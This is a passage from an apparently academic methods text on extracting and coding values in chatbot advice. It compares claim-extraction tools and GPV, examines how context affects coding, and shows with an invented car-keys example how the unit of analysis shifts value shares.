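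With GPT-5.2 as the extractor, the average overlap ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, depending on which model had written the reasoning. Across six extractors, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. These figures are fairly high given that two claims had to match exactly to count as the same. But a logic puzzle has a fixed set of objects and rules, which makes exact matches much easier than they would be in advice.

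Legal text gave less consistent results. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a model to extract the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, with the same prompt, model version, temperature and random seed. The two runs agreed on the issues with an F1 of 78.3%, compared with 88.1% between two human experts. For the citations attached to those issues, the F1 was 73.2% between runs and 97.1% between experts. Legal issues are larger than atomic claims, but extracting either requires judging what counts as a separate point.

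Extraction also varies with the model used. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) had several models turn the same reasoning into networks of linked facts, then correlated the size and structure of these networks with those of GPT-4o's. Most correlations were high, and the lowest was 0.57. These correlations show whether two models produced larger or denser networks for the same pieces of reasoning, but not whether they extracted the same facts.

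The kind of content may affect the results more than the particular run does. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model filled in the same 44-question form about one research paper eight times. The average similarity between its answers was 0.664 overall, 0.921 for factual questions such as publication details, and 0.551 for questions that asked for a justification. Advice about an ageing father is more like a justification than like publication details, so the claims extracted from it will probably vary more between runs than the studies of factual text suggest. Researchers can measure this variation by running the extraction several times and comparing both the claims and the codes, since differently worded lists of claims may still lead to the same codes.

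## Extracting value-laden statements instead of facts

VeriScore and Claimify deliberately leave out advice and opinions, so anyone who used either method unchanged to code values would lose much of the evidence before coding began.

### What a fact extractor removes

Metropolitansky and Larson had people label whether each sentence in a set of Microsoft Copilot answers contained a verifiable claim. Of the 5,900 sentences left after they removed ambiguous and unusable ones, 63% did, so a method that extracts only verifiable claims would drop up to 37%. Some of the dropped sentences would express no values, because they only introduce a list or make a vague generalisation. But Copilot based these answers on web searches, and personal advice would probably lose a larger share of its sentences.

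Their labelling guidelines also treat a chatbot's refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I'm unable to respond to this question", as containing no verifiable claim. Questions to the user, such as "What do you think?", were among the sentences they removed as unusable. Both refusals and questions can express values. If someone asked for help hiding their father's car keys and the chatbot declined to help without his knowledge, the refusal might be the only sign of respect for his autonomy.

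Claimify can also remove the part of a sentence that expresses a value and keep the rest. One Copilot answer said that logging, mining and other human activities threaten some organisms, which may not survive much longer without conservation efforts. Claimify kept the threats but classified the remark about conservation as speculation and dropped it. In an example from its prompt, "Smith's advocacy for renewable energy is crucial in addressing these challenges" becomes "Smith advocates for renewable energy". This removes the writer's endorsement of Smith's cause and leaves only Smith's own view.

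Extracting only verifiable claims discards the most from texts about personal conflicts. One of the sources for VeriScore was Scruples, a collection of anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When Song and colleagues gathered texts to train their own extractor, they took half as many from Scruples as from the other sources, because most of its posts are subjective and yield "No verifiable claim". Yet these posts are much closer than biographies to the question about the car keys. Ordinary chatbot use falls somewhere in between. GPT-4's replies to prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations had 0.92 verifiable claims per sentence, compared with 2.08 for biographies.

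In the reply about the keys, the first sentence is a judgement about who should decide, and the next two give advice. Only "Reaction time slows with age" is a verifiable fact, so extracting facts would leave only that sentence. If a coder labels it as safety, the reply is recorded as 100% safety and 0% autonomy. A coder who thinks a bare fact expresses no value would have nothing to code.

An extractor that keeps everything would recover the advice but also produce many useless claims. Song and colleagues' annotators complained that SAFE produced trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split sentences into overlapping claims. Coding values requires an extractor that selects statements for what they show about values.

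### Turning a text into perceptions

In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), a method that turns a text into "perceptions", short standalone statements that each reveal a value of the text's author. They tested it on people's blogs and then applied it to language models.

The term comes from a psychological theory that people notice what matters to them. When a town plans a new park, a person who values pleasure will think about recreation, while a person who values economic efficiency will think about the cost.

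A program first divides the text into chunks of 250 tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. This is somewhat under 200 English words, so the 40-word reply about the keys fits easily into one chunk. Ye and colleagues kept the chunks small to improve the quality of the next step, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo lists the perceptions in each chunk. They set four criteria:

- A perception expresses a value and accurately describes the author.
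- It is atomic, so nobody could divide it into smaller units.
- It includes enough context to make sense alone.
- Together, the perceptions cover everything in the text that bears on the author's values.

Under these criteria, advice counts if it reveals what the author values, and a date usually doesn't count, however easy it is to verify.

The prompt contains one worked example, a blog post by someone preparing to take religious vows. The blogger gives the date, is happy to return and see old classmates, and says it was nice to see a beloved professor, who opened the programme with a talk. The sample answer lists two perceptions. The first combines happiness at returning with meeting the classmates, though a fact extractor would probably separate them. The second is appreciation for the professor "and his teachings", although the blogger praised only the professor.

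Given Wanner and colleagues' findings about prompt examples, this one probably leads the model to produce fairly large perceptions despite the instruction to make them atomic. It may also lead the model to infer attitudes, for example by turning "Reaction time slows with age" into "Concern about the safety of older drivers". A coder would then be labelling the model's interpretation, which already names the value.

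### Scoring and averaging perceptions

Ye and colleagues trained ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B, to score each perception. Its training data came from psychological questionnaires and from a collection of everyday situations that a model had labeled with values. Researchers can give it any list of values, such as "autonomy" and "safety".

For each pair of a perception and a value, ValueLlama makes two classifications. Relevance is whether the perception has anything to do with the value. Valence is whether it supports the value, opposes it, or could do either depending on the context. The score is:

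w = p(support) − p(oppose)

Here p(support) and p(oppose) are the probabilities ValueLlama gives those labels, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A pair gets a score only if the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and ValueLlama classifies the valence as support or oppose. Otherwise the value counts as unmeasured for that perception, which, unlike a score of zero, leaves the average unchanged.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ValueLlama gives the perception "The father should decide whether to drive" a 0.95 probability of being relevant to autonomy, 0.90 of supporting it and 0.04 of opposing it. The autonomy score is 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. If the perception's probability of being relevant to safety is only 0.30, it gets no safety score.

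GPV then averages the scores for each value:

average for a value = sum of its scores / number of perceptions with a score for it

If three perceptions score 0.86, 0.70 and 0.84 for autonomy, the average is 0.80. Ye and colleagues treat this average as a measure of how important the value is to the author. But each score reflects ValueLlama's confidence that the text supports the value, so "The decision is his" and "He has an absolute right to decide" could both score close to 1, although the second is much more emphatic.

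### How well the method has been tested

To check the parsing, four graduate students with training in psychology reviewed 88 perceptions from 20 blog segments. On average, they judged that 89.7% expressed a value and described the author accurately, 95.7% were atomic, and 87.8% made sense alone. They also noted perceptions the model had missed, and put coverage at 93.8%. These figures may not apply to chatbot advice, which is mostly about what someone else should do, because they come from personal blogs, where authors write about their own feelings.

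On 200 questionnaire items for 50 values kept out of its training data, ValueLlama was 90.0% accurate for relevance and 91.5% for valence, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Of these items, 146 supported their value and 54 opposed it, so a program that always answered "support" would have been right 73% of the time. Ye and colleagues describe all the items as associated with the values they tested. If so, the relevance figure measures how often ValueLlama recognises a value that is present, but not how often it wrongly reports one that is absent. Psychologists also write questionnaire items to express a particular value clearly, which few sentences of advice do.

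Ye and colleagues then measured the values of 17 language models. GPT-4o wrote five questions for each value, mostly dilemmas in which the tested model had to justify its choice. One was whether a team member with a different vision for a project should follow their own path or conform to the team's plan. These questions invite a model to discuss values openly, so perceptions are probably easier to extract from its answers than from ordinary replies.

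Of 19,910 pairs of a perception and a value, 86.8% had the same direction as the model's overall score for that value. For example, if a model supported security on average, a perception that supported security counted as consistent. Much of this agreement, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence of stability, arises because most perceptions support the value they are paired with. In their counts, 80.9% of the pairs were supportive, so labelling every model a supporter of every value would have produced 80.9% agreement.

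The figure also varied greatly between values. It was 97% for benevolence and 96% for achievement, which alone made up more than a third of the pairs. It was 87% for security, 83% for self-direction (the closest of Schwartz's values to autonomy), 60% for hedonism and 58% for tradition. Low agreement doesn't necessarily indicate an error, since a model may support tradition in one dilemma and oppose it in another.

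The averages do contain information about whole models. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of two models was safer. With the set of values that worked best for each tool, it was right 85.6% of the time using GPV's scores and 56.7% using questionnaire scores. With Schwartz's values, its accuracy using GPV's scores was 73%.

None of these tests measured how much of the value-laden content in an AI reply GPV captures. Ye and colleagues also did not divide the same replies into larger and smaller perceptions to see whether the scores changed. A researcher would need both results to know how much of a reply supports each value.

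### Later studies that use GPV

Other researchers have adopted the method without filling these gaps. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) applied GPV to replies from 693 language-model subjects to 123 questions, one for each value on its list. The aim was to find which values tend to occur together. Errors in individual replies matter less for that than for measuring the balance of values within one reply.

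*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) used GPV to label values and described it as accurate and extensively tested on people, but the original evidence is weaker. Ye and colleagues compared GPV's scores for 791 blogs with those from an established dictionary of value-related words. Correlations for the same value ranged from almost zero to 0.14. Correlations this low can't show that GPV is accurate, though the dictionary may well be the poorer measure because it only counts words.

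Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *STONIC*. They gave 5,144 situations, including everyday dilemmas and AI risks, to 35 versions of mostly small, openly available models. Each model had to write a concise answer describing what should be done and why, similar to the advice in the reply about the keys. The researchers then scored the same answers in five ways.

GPV found at least one of Schwartz's ten values in only 53.1% of the answers, while the other four methods found one in 96% or 97%. One of those four used GPV's parser but replaced ValueLlama with DeBERTa, the small language model that Yeste and Rosso trained to label sentences, and it found values in 96.3% of answers. The parser must therefore have produced perceptions for almost every answer, so when GPV found no value, the cause was usually ValueLlama's scoring.

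The other methods may have found too many values, so ValueLlama didn't necessarily miss values in almost half the answers. FULCRA, a model that scores a complete reply, found several values in almost every answer, and its top two scores were usually nearly identical. Chetvergov and colleagues had three people label each of 200 answers, and the labellers agreed only moderately about which values were present. Compared with their majority labels, FULCRA had an F1 score of 0.81 on the 91 answers for which its output was available, and GPV's parser with DeBERTa scored 0.63 on all 200. These scores can't safely be compared directly because the samples differ, but extracting statements well clearly doesn't guarantee coding their values well.

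The study also has some evidence about unit size, though not about perceptions. DeBERTa scored each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with the sentence scores averaged. The two methods ranked the values in almost the same order, but gave different top values for about 18% of answers.

### Averages and shares

GPV's average measures how strongly a reply supports a value when the value appears, as far as the scores measure strength. Even with a perfect set of perceptions, it would not measure how much of the reply supports the value. The value share measures how much of the coded content belongs to that value.

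If each of the seven claims in the reply about the keys, three for autonomy and four for safety, scores 0.8 for its value, both averages are 0.8, and the shares are 43% for autonomy and 57% for safety. If the chatbot added ten claims about crash risks, each scoring 0.8 for safety, a reader would notice that the reply had turned into a warning. Autonomy's share would fall to 3/17, or 18%, but both averages would still be 0.8.

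For the same reason, some differences in extraction don't change an average. Joining the three tests into one claim that scores 0.8 leaves safety's average unchanged, though it changes the shares. But when scores differ, the average can change. Suppose the tests each score 0.9 for safety and the remark about reaction time scores 0.3. If the tests are extracted as one claim, the average is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60. If they are extracted as three, it is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.75, because the tests carry more weight.

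Averages can also hide a conflict within a reply. "His independence matters, but take the keys today" might yield one perception that scores 0.8 for autonomy and another that scores −0.8. The average is zero, so the reply could appear unrelated to autonomy. Counting support and opposition separately would show one code for each.

Chetvergov and colleagues' results show how far strength and frequency can diverge in real answers. These figures are for GPV's scores:

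| Value | Answers in which GPV detected it | Average score when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 28.5% | 0.30 |
| Security | 16.7% | 0.84 |
| Universalism | 4.5% | 0.96 |

Of the ten values, universalism had the highest average and appeared least often. Self-direction appeared most often but had the second-lowest average, which could reflect weak support or a mixture of support and opposition. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that security mattered far more than self-direction in the models' answers, although self-direction came up in many more of them. Detection rates count whole answers, so they don't show how much of each answer a value took up. Measuring that still requires dividing the answers into units and counting those that express each value.

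### An extraction rule for value coding

A rule for extracting those units can combine GPV's focus on values with some of the safeguards in Claimify. It could read as follows:

The extractor should list every statement in which the reply gives advice, makes a judgement, expresses an opinion, asks a question, gives a warning or refuses a request, along with any fact the reply offers as a reason or an objection. It should keep hedges such as "might" and "probably" and preserve the force of the advice, so "ask him" must not become "make him". It should also keep each condition with the advice it limits, and keep words such as "but" that mark a contrast. If the reply reports someone else's view, the extractor should name that person. It should use the question and the rest of the reply to replace unclear words, put any added words in square brackets, and name a value only if the reply names it.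 Items in a list should stay together if they serve the same purpose and be separated otherwise. The extractor should label the role of each statement, such as advice, judgement, refusal, question, reason or objection.

The extractor may not name values, because the coder should decide which values a statement expresses and might otherwise just copy the extractor's interpretation. The role labels are mainly for facts such as "Reaction time slows with age", which can be a reason in one reply and an objection in another. They let the extractor record this difference without rewriting the fact.

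Applied to the reply about the keys, the rule gives five statements:

| Statement | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The decision [about driving] is [the father's]. | Judgement | Autonomy |
| 2. Start by asking [the father] how he feels about driving. | Advice | Autonomy |
| 3. If [the father] wants to continue [driving], respect that. | Advice | Autonomy |
| 4. But [if the father wants to continue driving,] ask him to take a road test, an eye exam and a medication review. | Advice | Safety |
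| 5. Reaction time slows with age. | Reason | Safety |

A fact extractor would keep only the fifth statement. Extracting value-laden statements gives value shares of 60% autonomy and 40% safety, and a coder can still see the polite "ask him" in the fourth statement and decide whether to code it for autonomy as well.

The reply contains no refusals or hedges, but suppose the chatbot had added "I can't judge whether he is safe to drive, though his doctor might be able to." The extractor would list the refusal and the suggestion about the doctor as two statements and keep the word "might". The coder could then decide whether the refusal shows caution, modesty or no value. Keeping hedges doesn't affect a simple share, which counts "he might consider a road test" and "he must take a road test" equally, but it lets a researcher score the second as stronger.

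This rule is a proposal that researchers would need to test on real replies. The instruction about lists will probably cause the most disagreement, because the extractor must judge what each item is for. The three tests stay together here because they all check whether the father can drive safely. But a medication review could also protect his health in ways unrelated to driving, so a project that coded health as a separate value might need to split the list.

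## How much context a unit needs to be coded correctly

"Reaction time slows with age" expresses no value on its own, but it supports safety when it follows a request that an 81-year-old driver take a road test. Labelling the sentence as a reason shows that it supports something, but not what it supports. A coder who sees too little of the surrounding text will miss the value, but with a lot of it may credit the sentence with values that only nearby sentences express.

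### The same sentences with more and less context

In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso measured how context affects the labelling of sentences from the ValuesML news articles and manifestos. Models labelled each target sentence when it was given by itself, with up to two neighbouring sentences on either side, and with the whole document, which averaged 28 sentences. For DeBERTa, a program marked the target sentence and added whole sentences on both sides up to a limit of 824 tokens, so the input always included the target but could omit the beginning or end of a long document.

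| Model | Sentence alone | With neighbours | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa large | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral Large | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

Giving the two DeBERTa models the whole document instead of the sentence alone raised their macro-F1, averaged over the 19 values, by 2.5 and 3.8 points (hundredths of macro-F1). Both models improved in all three training runs. The other three models, which were given only a prompt with definitions, all scored lower with the whole document, and Qwen lost 4.4 points.

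Yeste and Rosso's explanation is that a longer text adds unrelated content and lengthens the prompt. DeBERTa could learn from thousands of labelled examples how to use the surrounding text, while the prompted models had to work it out from instructions. This doesn't explain everything in the table, because adding two neighbours on either side lowered the larger DeBERTa's score by 3.5 points even though it was trained. Yeste and Rosso also did not test whether DeBERTa gained from the information in the documents or just from longer input. Worked examples in the prompt might have helped the prompted models.

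The score can change only slightly even when many labels change. For the smaller DeBERTa, adding the document changed the set of labels on 52.8% of sentences. Of those sets, 25% became exactly right, 18% stopped being exactly right, and the rest were wrong with and without the document.

Context also improved the coding of some values more than others. Giving the smaller DeBERTa the whole document raised its F1 by 7.3 points for Self-direction: action, 4.8 for Security: personal and 3.1 for Security: societal. If the same holds for chatbot replies, coding each sentence without its context would reduce accuracy more for autonomy than for safety.

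Notes about the values helped more reliably than extra text from the document. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short notes that define the values, give coding advice and contrast similar values, such as personal and societal security. For each input, a program added the two notes closest to it in meaning, which raised every model's average score in every condition by 1.3 to 3.0 points. When they substituted random notes, Gemma lost most or all of the benefit, but the smaller DeBERTa kept most of it.

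The notes could also cause errors. In one sentence, a commissioner conceded that irregular arrivals must be handled better. DeBERTa correctly labeled the sentence "Conformity: rules" without the notes, but wrongly added societal security when given a note about that value.

### Rewriting a claim to stand alone

Methods for extracting claims usually decontextualize each claim, which means rewriting it to include the context it needs. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) requires that a reader be able to interpret the rewritten sentence without the original text, and that it be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence was in its context.

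Choi and colleagues asked annotators to edit sentences from Wikipedia so that they stood alone. In the training data, 31% of the sentences already did, 60% did after small edits such as replacing "she" with a name, and 9% could not be rewritten this way. They chose Wikipedia after finding in a pilot study that news and literary text were much harder to edit like this. Advice that depends on a user's question about a parent is probably harder to edit too.

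The definition deliberately excludes implicature, which is what a sentence suggests without stating. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup and is told that its best result was reaching the 2018 final. The rewritten answer must name Croatia and the World Cup but need not preserve the implied "no".

This is a serious gap for value coding. "Reaction time slows with age" already stands alone under the definition, so a rewriter could correctly leave it unchanged, even though its support for safety is an implicature. Rewriting would fix "respect that" but not the sentence in the reply that most needs its context.

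A rewriter could spell out the implication by writing, for example, "Reaction time slows with age, so the father should take a road test". But that claim is less atomic because it combines a fact with a recommendation. The chatbot already made the recommendation in the previous sentence, so a coder might count it twice.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) defines a "molecular fact" as a claim with enough context to settle what it means and as little else as possible. A claim about Ann Jansson may need the words "the Swedish footballer", because evidence about another person with that name could otherwise seem to support it. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her more precisely, but few documents about her would confirm every detail.

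Gunjal and Durrett also tested whether rewrites add too much to a claim. In one example, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim that a certain compilation album was released that year. They had a model write an article that confirmed the date but not that the album was a compilation. A checker then accepted the short claim and rejected the longer one. Such reversals affected 13.4% of claims with a simple rewriting prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's stricter one. After reading these cases, they judged that the rewrite had added too much in 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from SAFE's.

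A rewrite must also show whom the words describe. In a blog post that Ye and colleagues use as an example, "friendly" and "goal" describe the blogger's deskmate, but a dictionary-based method counts both towards the blogger's values.

### Showing the coder the claim and its context

A coder can instead see the short claim and its context together, with instructions to judge only the claim. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) introduces a fact-checking method that works this way, as well as the DnD extraction prompt.

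They begin with an invented biography that says Quentin Tarantino was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. One short claim from it, "He was a director", is true, but rewriting it to stand alone produces "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. The rewrite also repeats the mistake about the 1930s, which another claim already covers.

In DnDScore, the judge model checks whether a short claim is true against a reference document, with the rewritten claim as context. Wanner and colleagues tested it on the biographies from FActScore. For claims extracted with the DnD prompt, the judge accepted 35.9% of short claims shown alone, 47.7% of rewritten claims, and 51.6% of short claims shown with their rewritten versions.

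Adding context changed the verdict on 17% of the short claims, nearly always from false to true. Pronouns seem to have caused some of the original errors, even though the judge was told whose biography it was checking. It rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same statement when it named Susan Sarandon.

With DnDScore, the judge can also accept a short claim whose rewrite contains an error. DnD added the wrong real name to a claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera had begun his wrestling career. The judge rejected the rewritten claim, but with DnDScore it accepted the short one. However, Wanner and colleagues support the method with examples like this and don't compare its verdicts with human ones, so the scores could be higher partly because context made the judge more lenient. They also say the method is not intended for opinions or other debatable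 claims.

A value coder could use the same layout without a rewritten claim. The coder would see the user's question and the whole reply, with one statement highlighted, and would code only the highlighted words. A project that does rewrite claims can keep the original words beside them. The system in *Attributable by Construction* (2026) stores each standalone claim with an exact quotation from the source, partly because rewriting can insert the wrong context. A program then searches the source for each quotation and drops the claim if it finds no match.

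Coders may ignore extra context. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), a study of abusive online comments, workers who received more of the preceding discussion tended to ignore it altogether. The researchers therefore showed them only the discussion title and the comment being answered, and asked whether that earlier comment was more or less toxic than the reply. A similar question for coding values might be "What is this sentence a reason for?"

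### Judging the pieces again beside the whole

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tested how much accuracy a fact-checker loses by judging the parts of a claim separately, and how much it can recover by returning to the full claim. They divided each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. Small open models looked for evidence on each part, and a program combined the results into one verdict.

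On short claims from the FEVER dataset, Gemma 2 9B was 88.7% accurate when it judged the whole claim and 61.1% accurate when it used its separate parts. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.7% when the model then checked whether any passage in the evidence supported or contradicted the full claim, and changed its verdict if necessary. Dividing the claims lowered accuracy in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and across those ten the extra check recovered 53.2% of the loss.

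Much of the loss came from forcing every claim into the same six categories. When Dey and Collomosse used ordinary atomic claims, the largest loss was 7.4 points, and some combinations did better than direct judgement. They then had the models judge each atomic claim again alongside the full claim, which is closer to what a value coder would do. This raised accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations. But the models also became more likely to answer "supported", and in 11 combinations a smaller share of those answers were backed by evidence that entailed the claim.

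Value coders could make a similar mistake. Someone who has just read about a road test, an eye exam and slowing reactions might code "Start by asking him how he feels about driving" as safety, because the reply as a whole seems cautious. Coders should use the context to interpret the highlighted words, but code only the values those words express.

### Testing whether missing context matters

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't judge consistently whether a claim contains "enough" context, so they test whether the missing context would change the result of a fact-check. One of their examples is the seemingly clear claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which comes from a sentence about his disagreement with the host of a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find that he opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, even though the original sentence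 could still be true.

For each claim, a model writes the fullest version it can from the context, or reports that there is nothing to add. A search program then looks for evidence on the two versions separately, and a model judges them. With Google Search, Claimify's claims gave these results:

| Result | Share of claims | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no missing context | 16.3% | Yes |
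| Both versions are supported, and the short version's evidence also supports the full one | 47.6% | Yes |
| Both versions are supported, but the short version's evidence doesn't support the full one | 7.9% | No |
| Only the short version's search finds evidence for both versions | 5.8% | Yes |
| The short version is supported and the full one isn't | 6.5% | No |
| The full version is supported and the short one isn't | 5.0% | No |
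| Neither version is supported | 10.8% | Yes |

The third result is a correct verdict for the wrong reason. The claim "Miller has been described as an architect" might come from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but be judged true because the search finds a John Miller who designs buildings.

In fact-checking, most missing context doesn't change the verdict. Most of Claimify's claims lacked some context, but adding it reversed the verdict for only 11.5% of them. The figure was between 11.9% and 13.0% for VeriScore, SAFE and DnD.

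The test could be adapted to values by asking whether a unit's code changes when its context returns. This is an adaptation, since Metropolitansky and Larson compared verdicts about truth, and their percentages say nothing about how often value codes would change. One group of coders would see each unit alone, and another would see it highlighted in the full conversation. The main result would be:

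context effect = units whose codes change / all units

Suppose we divide the reply about the keys into its four sentences and split the third at "but". Four of the five units would probably keep their codes, three for autonomy and one for safety. "Reaction time slows with age" would change from no code to safety, so the context effect would be 1/5. Safety's value share would rise from 1/4 to 2/5.

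Total shares alone are not enough to measure the effect of context, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. *Toxicity Detection* points out that context makes some comments seem more toxic and others less. A later study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), found that posts unaffected by context were so common that giving detectors the context had no visible effect on their average scores. Value coders should therefore report the units whose codes changed separately from the rest.

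A code can also change when the context is uninformative, because coders disagree anyway and any extra text might affect them. A control based on Yeste and Rosso's random notes would show a third group each unit inside an unrelated reply. If coders gave "Reaction time slows with age" a safety code as often there as in the reply about the keys, they would be reacting to the extra text itself rather than to the advice about driving.

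### When a concession is split

Context can change how strongly a clause supports a value even when the code stays the same. In the third sentence of the reply, "respect that" looks like unqualified support for autonomy if the coder sees only the words before "but". The tests that follow qualify it. The chatbot could have put the same two pieces of advice the other way round:

> Ask him to take a road test, an eye exam and a medication review, but if he wants to continue, respect that.

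Now the father's wish seems to take priority even if the tests go badly. A coder who saw the clauses separately would give each version one code for autonomy and one for safety, or 50% each, and the missing-context test would show no change.

Coders who see both clauses could record the difference by rating how strongly the sentence supports each value, from 0 to 2. They might give the original sentence 1 for autonomy and 2 for safety, and the reversed sentence 2 for autonomy and 1 for safety. Autonomy's weighted share would then be 33% in the original and 67% in the reversed version. These scores are invented, and other coders might see a smaller difference.

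Always giving less weight to whatever comes before "but" would be simpler, but it would treat different concessions alike. In "His independence matters, but take the keys today", the second clause overrides the first. In the original reply, the user can follow both pieces of advice, and the father may well pass the tests and keep driving.

Rewriting can remove the contrast completely. Choi and colleagues' annotators deleted linking words such as "therefore" when these made sense only in context. Following that practice, a rewriter could turn "But ask him to take a road test" into a plain recommendation. If "but" is kept, the coder can tell that something came before it, but not what, and needs the clauses on both sides to score the sentence. The coder also needs the preceding sentence to code "Reaction time slows with age". "The decision is his" supports autonomy even without context.

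## How the choice of unit changes each value's share

Coders who see the full context and agree about what every part of a reply means can still disagree about which value takes up more of it. The disagreement appears when they calculate each value's share, which is the proportion of the reply's value codes assigned to that value.

### Autonomy's share of the reply about the keys

Suppose coders work sentence by sentence and may give a sentence two codes. Three sentences support autonomy and two support safety, with the third sentence counted for both. Autonomy's share is three of the five codes, or 60%.

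Coders who mark spans can count words instead of codes. If they split the third sentence just before "but" and mark every word, each value gets 20 of the reply's 40 words, so autonomy's share is 50%. Three of the seven atomic claims support autonomy, which is 43%. If the extractor keeps the three tests together in one claim, autonomy has three of five claims and its share returns to 60%.

All these shares rise if a coder sees "Reaction time slows with age" without its context and gives it no code:

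| Unit | Autonomy's share | Share if the last sentence has no code |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, with up to two codes each | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Words in marked spans | 20/40 = 50% | 20/35 = 57% |
| Claims | 3/7 = 43% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Claims, with the three tests as one | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |

A researcher could therefore describe the same 40 words as leaning towards autonomy, evenly balanced or leaning towards safety.

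If coders count words, splitting a list into pieces doesn't change any value's share, but the share still depends on how much text they include in each span. With the tighter spans used earlier, such as "respect that" instead of the whole clause, autonomy has 11 words and safety has 19, so autonomy's share is 37%. Word counts also give more weight to values expressed in longer phrases. "The decision is his" is the firmest statement of autonomy in the reply, but it has only one word more than "a medication review".

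### The odds rule

The change in autonomy's share from 60% to 43% is easier to understand using odds. The odds of autonomy against safety, which are the number of autonomy codes divided by the number of safety codes, are 3/2 by sentence and 3/4 by claim.

Take any two values, a and b. Let m_a be the number of sentences coded for a, and let k_a be the average number of claims for a that each of those sentences yields. The reply then contains m_a × k_a claims for a and, by the same reasoning, m_b × k_b claims for b. Dividing one by the other gives:

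odds by claim = (m_a / m_b) × (k_a / k_b)

The first fraction is the odds by sentence, so moving from sentences to claims multiplies the odds by k_a/k_b. Here k_a and k_b are the average numbers of claims the extractor produces from each sentence expressing value a or value b.

In the reply about the keys, each of the three autonomy sentences contains one autonomy claim, so k_a is 1. One of the two safety sentences contains three safety claims and the other contains one, an average of two, so k_b is 2. The rule gives odds of 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which matches the count of three autonomy claims to four safety claims. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives autonomy's share of the claims, which is 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

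The rule follows from arithmetic alone, provided that every claim coded for a value comes from a sentence coded for that value. If an extractor adds a claim expressing concern for safety when no sentence expressed it, the rule no longer holds exactly.

Extracting more claims doesn't by itself change the shares. If one prompt yields twice as many claims as another for every value, each value's share is the same under both. When coding moves from sentences to claims, the shares of two values stay the same only if their sentences yield the same number of claims on average. With three or more values, one share can stay the same by chance while the others change. Suppose autonomy has 50% of the sentence codes, safety 25% and honesty 25%, and each autonomy sentence yields two claims, each safety sentence three and each honesty sentence one. By claim, autonomy still has 50%, but safety rises to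 37.5% and honesty falls to 12.5%.

The choice of unit most affects shares in replies where two values are closely balanced, which are also the replies that interest researchers most. Halving a value's odds lowers a share of 60% to 43%, but lowers a share of 95% only to about 90%.

### Lists and elaboration

Lists are the most common way for one value to gain claims without gaining sentences. If the chatbot had listed six tests instead of three in its third sentence, autonomy's share would fall from 43% to 30% by claim but stay at 60% by sentence.

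Layout can also change a value's share. *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues, 2011), written for a study of election manifestos, counts every bullet point as a sentence and attaches the words that introduce a list to its first item. If the chatbot had put the three tests in bullets, its third sentence would count as three. The first would carry both values and the other two only safety, so autonomy would get three of seven codes, or 43%. That would change autonomy's share by sentence as much as extracting claims did.

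Lists can also reverse a comparison between two replies. Here is a second invented answer to the same question:

> The decision is his. You could start by asking him how he feels about driving. If he wants to continue, you could ask him to take a road test. Reaction time slows with age.

The second chatbot's reply has two sentences that support autonomy and two that support safety. Each yields one claim, so autonomy's share is 50% by either unit. In the original reply, autonomy's share is 60% by sentence and 43% by claim. The original therefore appears to give autonomy more room than the second reply does if coders count sentences, but less if they count claims. This reversal could not happen if the ratio of claims per autonomy sentence to claims per safety sentence (k_a/k_b) were the same for both chatbots, because switching from sentences to claims would then multiply the odds for autonomy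 in both replies by the same number.

That ratio may generally disadvantage autonomy. A chatbot can say once that the decision belongs to the father, and there is little to add. Safety advice includes several concrete items, such as tests, documents, phone numbers and warning signs. If this pattern is common, counting claims will tend to favour values that people protect with several precautions over values that they respect by leaving someone alone. This is an inference from how such advice usually reads, and nobody seems to have measured it in chatbot replies.

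### Units with no value

The value share leaves out units that express no value, but a researcher could divide by all units instead. In the reply about the keys, three of the four sentences (75%) support autonomy and two (50%) support safety. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the third sentence counts towards both values.

Dividing by all sentences prevents a coder's error about one value from changing another value's figure. If a coder misses the safety in the last sentence, autonomy's figure stays at 75%, whereas its value share rises from 60% to 75%. But padding lowers the figure. If the chatbot opened with "This is a hard situation" and closed with an offer to answer more questions, autonomy's figure would fall from 75% to 50%, though the advice would be the same.

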